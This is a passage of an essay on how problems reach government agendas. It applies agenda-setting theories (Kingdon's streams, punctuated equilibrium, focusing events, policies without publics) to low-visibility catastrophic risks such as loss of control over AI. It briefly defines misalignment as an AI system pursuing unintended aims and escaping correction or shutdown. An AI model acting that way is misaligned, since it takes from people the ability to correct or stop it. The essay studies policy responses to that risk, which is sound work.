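# How AI risks reach the government policy agenda: visibility, state capacity and legitimacy

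## What makes a condition a problem for government

In the study of public policy, a condition is a state of affairs that people put up with. It becomes a problem when they believe that someone should do something about it. Agenda setting is the process by which a few problems then get the government's attention, out of the many more that might deserve it. Most conditions, including many that do serious harm, never get that far.

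In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten human civilisation if its aims did not match human values, and other researchers share this worry. The danger they describe is a low-visibility catastrophic risk, meaning a possible very large disaster that has not yet happened and that ordinary people cannot see building up. It is an open question whether such a danger can reach a government's agenda in the same way as road deaths or dirty air.

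Deaths in car crashes show how a condition becomes a problem. As long as most people regard these deaths as bad luck, or as something to accept in exchange for having cars, they are a condition. They become a problem once enough people believe that seat belts would prevent many of them and that government could make manufacturers fit belts and drivers wear them, even if the crashes themselves haven't changed. People may still disagree about what kind of issue it is. Perry and Uuk (2019), whose essay *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* applies theories of policymaking to AI, note that a seat-belt law can be seen as a safety measure or as paternalism, in which the state interferes in a choice that adults should make for themselves.

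James Anderson, who wrote a widely used American textbook on the subject, includes both steps in his definition of a policy problem. *Explaining Policy Problems* (Mauldin 2023) quotes him defining it as a condition that produces needs or dissatisfaction and "for which relief or redress by governmental action is sought". The second half of the definition generally excludes conditions such as unhappy marriages, which cause plenty of dissatisfaction but few demands for legislation.

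John Kingdon, a political scientist who published the best-known study of agendas in 1984, examined what leads people to see a condition as a problem. According to SuperSummary's account of his book, this depends on their values, comparisons with other countries or groups, and the category in which they place the condition. Perry and Uuk give the example of disabled people's poor access to buses. If this is a transport matter, a city can buy some special vans, but if it is a civil rights matter, the city has to upgrade the buses and subways themselves, at much greater cost. *Political agenda setting*, following Anderson, describes naming a public problem as a political act that also influences which people and organisations take part in the debate.

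### The three tests

Perry and Uuk draw on the 2010 edition of Anderson's textbook (the ninth edition is Anderson, Moyer and Chichirau, 2022, *Public Policymaking*) for three basic requirements that a condition must meet to become a problem for government. The public must find the condition intolerable, government must be able to do something about it (state capacity), and people must generally see it as a legitimate area for government to work on.

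Hall, Land, Parker and Webb had published a similar scheme in 1975. According to *Agenda setting*, a chapter of the textbook *Making Health Policy*, they held that an issue reaches a government's agenda only when both the issue and the likely response to it rate high on legitimacy, feasibility and support.

Legitimacy appears in both lists with nearly the same meaning. Hall and colleagues require ministers to believe that they have a right, or even a duty, to intervene, while Anderson's version depends on what people in general accept. Under either definition, what counts as legitimate intervention changes over time. Governments once left smoking in workplaces alone and now regulate it, while many countries have repealed their laws against homosexual activity. Legitimacy also depends on which government is intervening. The European Union took up overweight in 2005, long after the condition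 had become obvious, and *Agenda-Setting* treats the decision as a puzzle because health care was the responsibility of the member states and the EU treaty forbade the harmonisation of laws on health grounds.

Feasibility corresponds to state capacity, which means having technical knowledge, money, skilled staff, administrative ability and working institutions. A government in a poor country may want to pay for health care out of taxes but be unable to collect them because so many people work outside the formal economy. The policy then fails even though the need is clear and the government has the right to meet it. At an early stage, though, people's belief that government can act matters as much as its actual capacity. *Understanding and Identifying Problems*, a chapter of an open textbook, borrows from Nelson (1984) the idea of "issue recognition", the moment when people notice a problem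 and see that government might be able to act on it.

The two schemes differ most in how they treat the public. Concern is a feeling about a condition, while support, as Hall and colleagues used the word, is backing for a response. People can dislike traffic jams, for example, but dislike road charges even more. Support also includes the backing of organised interests and the government's popularity, as well as public opinion on the issue.

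A policy can have legitimacy and feasibility but lack support from organised groups, as happened in Bangladesh in 1982. Lieutenant-General Ershad seized power in a coup, appointed a committee of eight experts on medicines within four weeks, and less than three months later issued an ordinance to regulate the drug trade. The policy banned over 1,600 products as useless, ineffective or harmful. *Agenda setting* credits it with legitimacy, because people expected new policies from a new government, and with feasibility, because a presidential ordinance needed no vote in parliament and cost the state almost nothing. Health professionals resisted the policy, and the drug industry, which had no seat on the committee, ran an advertising campaign against the list. Ershad could override them as a military ruler, but an elected government would have had a harder time. The elected government is the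 more relevant comparison for AI, because the companies that a law would bind are also an organised interest.

Hall and colleagues treated each quality as a matter of degree. Anderson's tests are also best treated as matters of degree, since few conditions completely pass or fail any of them.

### Three agendas, and the distance to a law

The word "agenda" covers several lists. The public agenda is the set of issues that the public and the media are discussing at a given time. Kingdon defines the governmental agenda as the list of subjects to which officials, and the people outside government who work closely with them, are paying serious attention. The decision agenda is the smaller list of subjects on which a government is about to decide.

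Each part of a government also has its own list. A president considers the economy and foreign relations, while a health ministry considers whether to approve a particular drug. All of these lists have limited room. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, notes that decision-makers who focus on one issue have to ignore 99 others, and that economic issues such as unemployment and tax always stay high on the agenda. He adds that small groups of officials and specialists handle most policy out of public view. An issue can therefore stay on the governmental agenda for years without reaching the public one. The public can also discuss an issue for months while officials do nothing.

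An issue can also reach the agenda without becoming law. Bill Clinton made health-care reform a priority of his 1992 campaign, but his administration failed to pass its bill. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a Brookings Institution report, reviews research on the gap between agenda and adoption. Herweg and colleagues (2015) distinguish between an "agenda window", which produces a proposal, and a later "decision window", in which party numbers and veto powers help determine whether the proposal passes. Øvald (2024) revised their account so that the agenda window produces only a commitment to act, and politicians then have to bargain over the content.

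A legislative hearing, a summit or a minister's speech is a sign that AI is on the governmental agenda, but weak evidence that a decision is near, especially because governments sometimes take a public position for tactical reasons. *Agenda setting* mentions the wish to look caring, to satisfy foreign donors or to confound the opposition, any of which can put an issue on the agenda even when nobody expects to carry out a policy.

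### Concern and salience, legitimacy and standing

Public concern is the share of people who say they find a condition worrying or intolerable when asked about it. Salience is how high they rank it against other matters, for instance when they vote. A person can worry about many things at once but can rank only one of them first. Surveys often measure concern, and readers often mistake the result for salience. Perry and Uuk cite a survey in which 82% of Americans wanted careful management of AI and robots. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and the figure doesn't show whether any of them would change their vote over the issue.

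Issues with low salience can still reach government, but different people decide them. Perry and Uuk expect public opinion to carry weight on salient and popular issues, while experts in the field tend to settle obscure technical ones. They apply this to two policies that might each reduce AI risk. A basic minimum income would move large sums between classes, so it would probably divide the whole country. Safety standards for AI would mostly involve regulators, experts and business. That could help an official who wants to act quietly, but it could equally help a company that wants weak standards.

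Legitimacy here means that people accept an issue as government's business. Standing is whether others accept that the people raising the issue are entitled to define the problem. Perry and Uuk argue that advocates need both to get a hearing from decision-makers, and suggest that those worried about extreme AI risks might first earn access by working on nearer-term ones.

According to the same essay, opponents of a proposal have familiar replies: the problem does not exist, it is not one for government, or the solution would do damage. Opponents can also attack a person behind the proposal instead of addressing the issue. One member of Ershad's committee, the doctor Zafrullah Chowdhury, had founded a health project that manufactured generic medicines, and he was later accused of using the committee to promote its business. The accusation challenged his place on the committee but had no bearing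 on whether the banned medicines worked.

### Which AI risks, and who can see them

"AI risk" covers several dangers that have little in common politically. Loss of control is the possibility that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, which researchers call "misalignment", and that people can no longer correct it or shut it down. AI-enabled weapons and large cyberattacks do not require misalignment, because the system may do exactly what a user who intends harm wants. States might also unsettle the military balance by adopting new weapons, a risk Perry and Uuk class as catastrophic. More immediate harms include job loss, biased decisions in areas such as lending and hiring, and harm to children, for example through chatbots or faked sexual images.

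People can observe parts of the nearer harms themselves. A parent may see a child's distress. A worker notices losing a job, but it is harder to tell whether the cause was AI or a bad year for the firm. Bias is even less visible to the individual. A rejected applicant knows about one rejection, but showing that a system treats one group worse than another requires comparing many decisions.

With weapons and cyberattacks, the public can see the attack but not the preparation for it. Patients will notice if a hospital's computers stop working, but they have no way of noticing a month earlier that software has become good enough to break into them.

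Loss of control is even less visible. Its early signs would most likely appear in tests and internal records at the companies that build AI systems, or in the work of specialists to whom those companies give access. Everyone else has to rely on what the companies and specialists report, so the standing of whoever gives the warning matters far more than it does for a harm that people can check against their own experience.

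### Seat belts, air pollution and loss of control compared

Air pollution falls between the other two cases because people can see smoke but not most of what it does to their lungs. It became a problem for government partly because people grew less willing to tolerate it. In *Air Pollution & Government Structure*, Coons linked the problem to growing cities and to rising public expectations of comfort. He thought acceptable solutions would be hard to produce with governmental structures from an earlier era.

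The United States then built its capacity to control air pollution in stages. Boyd (2019) begins the chronology in *The Clean Air Act's National Ambient Air Quality Standards* with the Clean Air Act of 1963, which provided for federal research and grants to the states and authorised conferences on pollution that crossed state lines. In 1970 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to set standards that protected health with an "adequate margin of safety". Thompson, in *Margin of Safety as a Risk-Management Concept in Environmental Legislation*, calls this a novel use of an idea from engineering. A margin of safety allows for what is not yet known, so the requirement shows that legislators have been willing to act before proof was complete, at least where a known pollutant was already in the air.

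| Condition | Public concern | State capacity | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people without seat belts | The deaths are visible, and officials can count them | Government can make manufacturers fit belts and fine drivers who do not wear them | Road safety is ordinary government business; some people object to compulsion as paternalism |
| Air pollution | People see and smell part of it; Coons pointed to rising expectations | Congress provided for research and state grants in 1963 and required health standards in 1970 | Wide acceptance, with argument about the limits |
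| Loss of control over AI | The disaster has not happened; concern depends on warnings from experts | Government has no count of harm to steer by and must first find out what AI systems can do | Protection from disaster is a core duty of the state; people dispute whether this danger is real enough to justify limits, and who is entitled to say so |

The bottom row is difficult because each test depends on the others. Officials could use the number of road deaths to alarm the public, choose a remedy and defend it against the charge of paternalism. Loss of control has no comparable number. The nearest substitute is expert opinion. In one survey that Perry and Uuk cite, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" outcome from human-level machine intelligence. Nobody can check that estimate against a record of past disasters, and anyone who distrusts the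 researchers can dismiss it. Perry and Uuk thought the danger too remote and abstract to give many people a reason to organise.

Legitimacy seems to be the smallest obstacle. Few people think a government should do nothing about an approaching catastrophe, and people usually accept tighter limits on their freedom when they believe an outside threat is real. But people disagree about whether the threat from AI is real, and a government that wants to settle the question needs staff and legal powers to examine private companies' systems. It would have to obtain both before the public had seen any disaster that might justify the expense.

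## 1960s to 1990s: theories of which problems get attention

The three tests do not explain why one issue passes them in a given year while an equally serious one waits for decades. Between 1962 and 1998, political scientists, most of them American, proposed several explanations. They worked mainly from issues of their own time, such as poverty, transport, oil spills and nuclear power. Few of them wrote about disasters that had not happened, so applying their theories to such dangers requires some inference.

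### Issues kept off the agenda

Around 1960, many scholars studying power in American cities followed Robert Dahl of Yale, who examined contested decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, and asked whose preferences had prevailed. In 1962, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method could detect only disputes that had reached a decision. They argued that power has a second face, in that a group may also work to strengthen the values and procedures that confine public debate to questions harmless to itself. They later called this practice nondecision-making.

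An issue can be kept off the agenda without anyone openly refusing to consider it. Bachrach and Baratz imagined a university teacher who resolves to attack his institution's policies at the next faculty meeting and then says nothing. He may fear looking disloyal, expect no colleague to support him, or assume that a committee would shelve his proposal. The minutes would contain no sign of a disagreement.

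Matthew Crenson applied the idea to air pollution in a 1971 book comparing two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, where a single company, U.S. Steel, dominated the economy, did not pass one until 1962. Crenson found little evidence that the company had campaigned against a law. He concluded that its reputation for power had discouraged people from raising the issue.

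Critics doubted that anyone could study decisions that never took place. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) calls the concept of nondecisions confused, because it covers both covert control by particular people and a more general bias in the political system, and argues that it does not help empirical research. An issue may also be missing from the agenda simply because people do not mind it. Crenson could partly answer this objection because Gary's air was dirty and he could compare Gary with a similar town that had acted. A researcher who studies a disaster that has not yet happened has no existing harm to point to. The issue may be missing from the agenda because powerful interests kept it off or because most people sensibly judged the danger to be small.

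On Bachrach and Baratz's account, a danger that has not yet injured anyone is very easy to keep off the agenda, because there are no victims to discourage from raising a grievance. A company that profits from a risky technology may only need to reinforce a belief that many people already hold, such as that technical matters should be left to engineers.

### How a dispute reaches a wider public

After Bachrach and Baratz explained how issues stay out of politics, the next question was how some get in anyway. E. E. Schattschneider had already observed in 1960 that the losing side in a private conflict has a reason to bring in bystanders, while the winning side would rather keep it private. In *The Politics of Agenda-Building* (1971), Cobb and Elder presented agenda-building as an alternative perspective for democratic theory. They published a book on the subject the following year.

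Cobb and Elder's book, as summarised in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, describes four audiences as nested circles. The smallest is the identification group, people who already sympathise with those raising the issue. Around it are attentive groups, which are easy to mobilise but only on certain issues. Next is the attentive public, educated and better-off people with a general interest in politics. The largest circle is the general public, who are less interested and less informed and notice an issue only if it has striking symbolic value. Cobb and Elder thought an issue was almost guaranteed a prominent place on the government's agenda once the general public was paying attention to it.

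Suppose some engineers believe a dam is unsafe. Their identification group consists of other engineers and perhaps the families living downstream. Environmental organisations may join as an attentive group, followed by newspaper readers interested in public affairs. By the time the general public is involved, people are mostly discussing whether the government is gambling with children's lives, and few are discussing the capacity of the spillway. Cobb and Elder held that this simplification is necessary, because technical detail puts most people off and only very broad goals allow different publics to take part.

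They also listed obstacles that can keep an issue off the agenda. Influence and membership of interest groups are unequal, and governments seriously consider only policies that differ slightly from what they already do. An issue may lack legitimacy simply because the state has never dealt with it before, or it may look too expensive or impossible to solve. Unforeseen events such as riots or natural disasters can help an issue past these obstacles, as can novelty or a link to a debate already under way.

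At first, unusually few people, mostly experts, worry about a danger with no victims, and they discuss it in mostly technical terms. Concern can still spread if advocates connect the danger to something people already discuss, such as jobs or the safety of children. But the topic that attracts the public may have little to do with the original worry. People who became interested in AI because of children's use of chatbots may want age limits, which would do nothing about loss of control.

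### The issue-attention cycle

Cobb and Elder focused more on how attention grows than on how long it lasts. In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that public attention rarely stays on any domestic issue for long, even when the problem is of "crucial importance to society" and remains largely unsolved. He described a five-stage cycle, which *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints from his article.

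1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public is not.
2. A dramatic series of events, such as the American city riots of 1965 to 1967, then produces alarmed discovery, together with enthusiasm about how quickly society can solve the problem.
3. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost. Besides money, it would require sacrifices from large groups, because the arrangements that cause the problem also benefit many people. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, for example, but they also give millions of people mobility.
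4. Interest declines. Some people become discouraged, others suppress a thought they find threatening, and others are bored. By then another issue is usually entering its second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue receives less attention, with occasional revivals, but the institutions and programmes created during the enthusiasm usually survive.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the issue-attention cycle, and that these tend to have three traits. A minority suffers much more from the problem than most people do, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it does not stay exciting. For example, when the urban riots of the 1960s ended and television stopped showing them every night, public interest in their causes fell sharply.

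Downs based the model on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it on 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982. They counted each time the government created, replaced or abolished an agency or bureau, and treated these changes as a sign of political attention. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. The 1970s, in which they included the first years of the 1980s, accounted for 67% of changes in environmental organisations, whereas no decade accounted for more than 29% of changes in natural resources organisations.

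Peters and Hogwood also compared the peaks in organisational activity with 79 Gallup polls that had asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, public concern and organisational activity peaked in the same decade. In four others organisational activity peaked a decade later, and in social welfare it peaked first. This fits the idea that governments respond to public opinion, although data grouped by decade cannot show which came first when both peaked in the same decade.

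Their most useful finding is that, in the areas they could compare, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. They could compare only a handful of areas, because those that peaked in the 1930s or 1970s had no data on one side of the peak. An agency can also change its policy without changing its structure, as the Army Corps of Engineers did on the environment. Even so, the result supports Downs's view that a burst of attention has lasting effects. One reason Peters and Hogwood give is that when an issue comes up for the second time, nobody has to establish that it is a legitimate concern of government, because the government already runs a programme for it.

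For a risk that has no victims yet, the pre-problem stage would be long, and it would probably take a dramatic event to end it. Attention would then fade as people learned how much the remedy would cost, possibly while the danger was still growing. The first months after such an event therefore matter a great deal, because a law or agency established then may outlast the public interest, while proposals still in draft when interest falls will have to wait for the next revival.

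### Three streams and a window

John Kingdon wanted to know why some proposals succeed at a particular moment after years of failure. In the late 1970s he repeatedly interviewed officials, congressional staff and others who worked on health and transport in Washington. His 1984 book borrowed from the "garbage can" model, a 1972 theory of organisations by Cohen, March and Olsen. As Signé explains, they doubted that organisations move through orderly stages from problem to solution. In their model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision often exist independently and combine unpredictably.

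Kingdon reduced these to three streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to regard as problems. Officials learn of them in three ways:

- An indicator is a regularly measured number, such as road deaths or infant mortality, that shows that a condition exists or is changing.
- A focusing event, such as a crash or a disaster, draws attention suddenly.
- Feedback is information about existing programmes, for example complaints from the public or evidence that a scheme costs more than planned.

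In the policy stream, specialists develop and criticise proposals, often for years before any politician wants one. Proposals survive if they are technically feasible, fit the values of the specialists and officials involved, and seem affordable. The politics stream includes elections, changes of personnel, interest group campaigns and what Kingdon called the national mood, meaning politicians' impression of what the public will accept.

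A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. Some windows open predictably, such as when the legislature must renew an expiring law. Others follow an accident or an election. Windows close when people feel they have dealt with the matter, when an attempt to act fails, when key officials leave, or when nobody has a workable proposal.

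Policy entrepreneurs are people or groups who work to attach a proposal to a problem and get the proposal adopted. They often have a solution before they have a problem. For example, supporters of public transport in American cities promoted much the same buses and trains first as a cure for traffic jams, then as a way to reduce pollution, and after the oil crisis as a way to save energy.

Later research has added detail on how entrepreneurs work. Signé describes Knaggård's (2015) idea of "problem brokers", who use knowledge, values and emotions to establish that something is a public problem but don't promote a particular solution. Johannesson and Qvist (2020) found that entrepreneurs can also shape the decision process by limiting who takes part, directing attention away from controversial details, or presenting a reform in small steps so that decision-makers commit to each part before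 they see the whole.

The problem stream is nearly empty for a danger that has not yet done any harm. Officials have no count of injuries, no disaster and perhaps no programme to give them feedback. Indirect measures, such as a technology's performance in tests, may serve as a substitute, but officials first have to accept that they are relevant. The other two streams can still fill, because specialists can prepare proposals in advance and an election can bring in a minister who already cares about the subject. In Kingdon's theory, a window can therefore open before any disaster, but this depends heavily on persistent advocates and political luck.

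### Causal stories

Kingdon's entrepreneurs need a problem that government could solve, and whether government could solve it depends partly on what people think caused it. Deborah Stone developed this point in a 1989 article, arguing that political actors compete to tell causal stories, accounts of how a harm came about that also indicate who should pay for it or stop it. *Developing Causal Stories* lists her four types, which differ in whether someone directed the action and whether anyone intended the result.

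| | Result intended | Result not intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone directed the action** | Intentional: a company chooses profit over pollution control | Inadvertent: a well-meant policy has a harmful side effect |
| **Nobody directed the action at the time** | Mechanical: a machine or a rigid routine carries out what its designers planned | Accidental: a hurricane destroys a town |

When a problem is in the accidental cell, government can do little except help the victims. Those who want regulation therefore try to move the problem to another cell, while those who fear regulation try to keep it there. *Punctuated Equilibrium* gives several examples of successful moves. Studies shifted the blame for injuries at work from careless workers to employers, and for road deaths from careless drivers to car manufacturers, and policy changed in each case. United States civil rights law also changed,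 to accept statistical evidence that a selection process could not have produced its results by chance instead of requiring proof that a particular person had meant to discriminate.

Stone's theory is less useful for working out which story will win. After the Los Angeles riots of 1992, people blamed police racism, immigration controls, the failure of 1960s social programmes, Republican neglect and a "poverty of values", and each explanation implied a different remedy.

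Causal stories normally begin with a harm and work backwards. If nobody has been harmed yet, advocates have to persuade people that a particular group will be responsible for something that may never happen. Opponents can say that any future harm would be an accident, or the fault of whoever misused the product. Advocates therefore have a strong interest in settling responsibility early, for example by getting developers to state publicly which risks they expect and what they will do about them. Those developers would then find it harder to claim that nobody could have known.

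### Policies without publics

Each of these theories gives an important role to people outside government who want something done. In 1991 Peter May pointed out that some fields have hardly any such people. He distinguished policies with publics, where organised groups press their demands, from policies without publics, where few groups exist and most citizens pay no attention. Preparing for earthquakes is a standard example of the second kind. Very few people campaign for stronger buildings before an earthquake, even though almost everyone would be glad of them afterwards.

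When a policy has no public, officials can work with scientists and engineers on technical standards without much conflict. But they have no organised support when the budget is under pressure, and local authorities or firms that ignore the policy are unlikely to face complaints. Lawmakers may pass a strict building code that inspectors have neither the staff nor the encouragement to enforce. May argued that policymakers in these fields have to think about designing a rule and also about creating a public, which they might do by informing people of the risk or supporting groups that will defend the policy later.

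Of these theories, this one best fits a low-visibility catastrophic risk. It suggests that government can take up such a danger through its experts, without wide public concern, and that the resulting policy will be fragile. A field may lack a public on only one side, because firms that would bear the cost of a rule know who they are and can organise, while the people the rule might save cannot know that they would have been victims.

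### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked in 1993 why policy in most areas stays much the same for decades and then changes very fast. They named the pattern punctuated equilibrium, after a theory of evolution in which species remain stable for long periods between short bursts of change. Their explanation combines two ideas from earlier research, that small groups of insiders make most policy and that public attention sometimes disrupts this.

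Insiders have a policy monopoly when they control both the institutions that decide an issue and the policy image, meaning the way people understand and discuss it. They protect the monopoly by presenting the issue as solved, dull or too technical for outsiders. Those who lose under this arrangement can try to change the image or look for another venue, such as a court, a state government or another committee of Congress, whose members may see the issue differently. *Punctuated Equilibrium* describes how the two moves reinforce each other. A new image attracts new participants, who take the issue to new venues, where its image changes again.

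Civilian nuclear power in the United States went through the whole sequence. After the Second World War the government promoted it as a source of cheap electricity, cleaner air and independence from imported oil. Once the government had committed itself, public attention fell, and the industry, a few congressional committees and the Atomic Energy Commission handled the details. From the late 1960s environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists used public hearings on reactor licensing to raise doubts about safety. By the 1970s negative newspaper articles had begun to outnumber positive ones. About twenty years had passed by then, and the government could not easily reverse the policy. Baumgartner and Jones thought such a challenge works best when scientists are already divided and the press is already critical.

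In later work, Jones and Baumgartner emphasised the limits of attention more. Specialised offices can handle many issues at once, but presidents, ministers and legislatures deal with only one or a few at a time, so a warning has to reach a certain strength before they respond.

Suppose a warning signal about some problem rises by one point every month. One government responds by strengthening its policy by one point each month. A second government does nothing until the signal is ten points ahead of its policy, then closes the whole gap at once.

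| Month | Warning signal | Policy change, proportional government | Policy change, threshold government | Left unanswered by the threshold government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 11 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 19 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

After twenty months both governments have strengthened their policies by twenty points, an average of one a month. The second made no change in eighteen of those months and a ten-point change in each of the other two. The standard deviation of its monthly changes, a measure of how widely they vary around the average, is three points. If the changes followed a normal (bell-shaped) curve with that average and spread, a change of ten points or more would occur about once in 740 months, rather than once in ten as it does here.

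Changes in real budgets follow a similar pattern. Jones and Baumgartner, with several colleagues, collected the yearly percentage changes in US federal spending authority for dozens of categories since the late 1940s. Most of the changes were tiny, few were moderate, and a small number were enormous, though far more than would be expected under a bell curve. Researchers have since found the same pattern in other countries. Unlike in the example, the small changes are rarely exactly zero, because agencies adjust for prices and wages every year. The pattern fits a threshold but does not prove that one exists, since other processes can also produce many small changes and a few very large ones.

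The same arithmetic shows why similar events can have different effects. Suppose an accident adds three points to the signal. In month 2 it raises the total to five, and the threshold government does nothing. In month 7 it raises the total to ten, and the government makes the full change at once. Newspapers would probably credit the accident, although seven of the ten points had accumulated beforehand. Competition from other issues would raise the threshold, so the same accident could have no effect even in month 7 during a war or recession.

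This is troubling for a danger that could cause a catastrophe the first time it occurs. If the disaster happens when the signal is at eight, the proportional government will have taken eight steps to prevent it, while the threshold government will have taken none. Baumgartner and Jones's theory suggests that governments will do almost nothing about such a danger for a long time and may then respond very strongly. The theory does not let us predict when that change will come, or whether it will come before the harm.

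### Focusing events

Kingdon had used the term "focusing event" loosely, for crises and disasters but also for powerful symbols and the personal experiences of policymakers. Thomas Birkland defined it more strictly in his 1997 book *After Disaster* and used the same definition in a 1998 article. Under his definition, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. People can reasonably regard it as harmful, or as revealing that greater harm is possible in future. The harm is concentrated in a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

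The last condition matters politically because officials or companies that learn of a failure first can prepare an explanation or keep the event quiet. When everyone finds out at the same time, critics can use the event before the dominant groups have established their own account of it.

Birkland tested the idea on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He used news coverage and congressional testimony to see whether these events changed what people discussed and who took part. The results differed by type of disaster. Seismologists and engineers formed an organised community that used earthquakes to argue for research and stronger buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable community, and discussion after them was mostly about relief for the victims. Oil spills brought environmental groups and industry into open conflict. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska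 in 1989, Congress passed an oil pollution law in 1990 that it had failed to agree on for more than a decade.

Signé concludes from Birkland's 1998 article that whether a focusing event opens a policy window depends on whether the public is already interested in the field, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. The effect of the accident in month 7 similarly depended on what had accumulated before it.

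An event can meet Birkland's definition without harming anyone if it reveals a possible greater harm, as a near miss at a reactor could. But the event must also be public, and its meaning must be fairly clear. A failure that a company discovers in its own tests and describes in a technical report six months later meets neither condition well, however serious it was. People would learn of it only after the company had chosen how to explain it, and they would have to decide whether a harmless incident was evidence of a future disaster.

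### Objections, and a challenge from machine-written text

The most common complaint about Kingdon's framework is that it is hard to prove wrong. After a government adopts a policy, a researcher can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and some kind of favourable mood. If nothing happens, the researcher can conclude that one of these streams was missing. For Signé, the question is whether the framework yields testable hypotheses or only describes events.

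Some of Kingdon's followers have tried to make his theory testable. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) set out five propositions with measurable signs for each stream, such as a sudden change in a social indicator, an acceptable cost, or limited organised opposition. In the same year Zahariadis suggested that analysts examine who has the authority to act, how people understand the problem, how severe it seems and how directly it affects decision-makers. These lists are an improvement because they allow a researcher to make forecasts. They still require much judgement, because the national mood has no agreed measure and the researcher must decide how much weight to give each sign.

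Focusing events present a similar difficulty, because if writers apply the term only to events that attracted attention, the claim that they attract attention is true by definition. Birkland dealt with this by identifying potential focusing events from their own features, such as suddenness and harm, and then checking whether the agenda had changed. This removes most of the circularity for earthquakes, which scientists record whether or not Congress reacts. It works less well for new technologies, because nobody keeps a complete list of near misses, and the ones people remember are likely to be those that drew a response.

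Lemor raises a more radical objection in a recent preprint, *The Death of Policy Process Theories?* He argues that Kingdon's framework, punctuated equilibrium and two other leading theories share five unstated assumptions about political information: people produce it, identifiable gatekeepers such as editors filter it, it reflects real public opinion, officials can tell it from noise, and it refers to events anyone can verify. AI systems can now write political text that readers cannot distinguish from human writing. Lemor concludes that the old theories are dying and proposes a new one that sets out when they can still hold.

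The warning is useful, but the conclusion goes too far. Politicians who judge the public mood from letters, online comments or social media could mistake a flood of machine-written messages for real demand, which would affect both Kingdon's politics stream and Cobb and Elder's wider audiences. Much of the rest of these theories depends less on authentic public opinion. Ministers have limited time whoever writes the messages, and more messages would increase the competition for their attention. Bachrach and Baratz already assumed that powerful groups manipulate what the public hears. Officials can still inspect buildings damaged by an earthquake, although a disputed incident inside a private company would be easier to obscure.

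Other scholars are less alarmed by the same technology. poltextLAB's *Agenda-setting studies in public policy in the age of AI* (2026) announces a review by Baumgartner, Bevan and Sebők of more than fifty years of research on agendas. They treat machine learning mainly as a tool for classifying larger collections of political text, and they want to build on the classic theories. This does not answer Lemor's concern, because better classification alone cannot show whether a person wrote a message or meant it.

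## 1970s to 2010s: how governments treated dangers the public could not see

Most theories political scientists proposed between the 1960s and the 1990s suggest that governments will neglect a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. Later research on psychology and elections added more reasons to expect neglect. But governments acted on two such dangers before anyone could identify a victim. In 1987 they agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and in 1998 NASA, the US space agency, committed to finding most of the large asteroids that pass near the Earth.

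### Rare catastrophes and the missing warning

Jonathan Wiener, a Duke University law professor who had worked on environmental policy in the White House, made the pessimistic case. He started from the "tragedy of the commons", in which many people each gain by overusing a shared resource, such as a fishery, until it collapses. Societies often avoid the collapse because the damage is gradual. As catches shrink and prices rise, people have time to agree on limits. Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, pointed out that a large asteroid or an engineered pathogen might instead cause a single sudden disaster, with no early signs and no time to respond. He called this the "tragedy of the uncommons".

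He named three causes of the neglect in a later lecture, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* lists them. The first is the unavailability heuristic. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall an event that has not happened. The second is mass numbing, which means that concern does not grow in step with the number of lives at stake, so one trapped child may move people more than an estimate of a billion deaths. The third is underdeterrence, a weakness of law and politics. The threat of punishment normally restrains careless companies and officials, but no company can pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, and a large enough disaster might leave no court to hear the case.

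Wiener also argued that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes and have to persuade everyone else. This reverses the usual pattern, in which the public is often more worried than the experts after an event such as a plane crash or a chemical leak.

Warnings may fail even if they are honest. Colo (2022), in *Cassandra's Curse*, analyses a mathematical game in which players contribute to a shared harm, such as pollution, after hearing from an expert whose claims they cannot check. The expert cares only about the welfare of society. When there are many players, or the possible damage is small, the players ignore the expert and act on what they already believed. This is probably because each player wants to pollute more than is good for everyone, knows that the expert wants less pollution, and so suspects exaggeration. The result depends on the advice being impossible to verify,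 so measurement is very valuable to anyone giving a warning.

There are objections to the pessimistic case. Wiener himself cites research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others which found that people sometimes overrate rare and dreaded risks and neglect routine ones. Ignoring a remote danger can also be sensible, because the number of possible catastrophes grows as officials consider lower probabilities, and a government cannot prepare for all of them. Some remedies are themselves dangerous. For example, an attempt to deflect an asteroid could break it into many pieces that are still heading for the Earth.

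In *Catastrophe*, one of the books Wiener was reviewing, the judge Richard Posner tried to set priorities by comparing costs and benefits. He valued human extinction at at least $600 trillion, counting $50,000 for each of 6 billion living people and 6 billion descendants. Wiener thought this much too low, because US agencies were then using about $7 million per life to assess health regulations. Even with a higher value per life, the comparison would still need the probability of each catastrophe, and Posner could not assign one to abrupt climate change, for example.

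### What people learn from a near miss

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. It might provide the experience that people lack when catastrophes are rare, without killing anyone.

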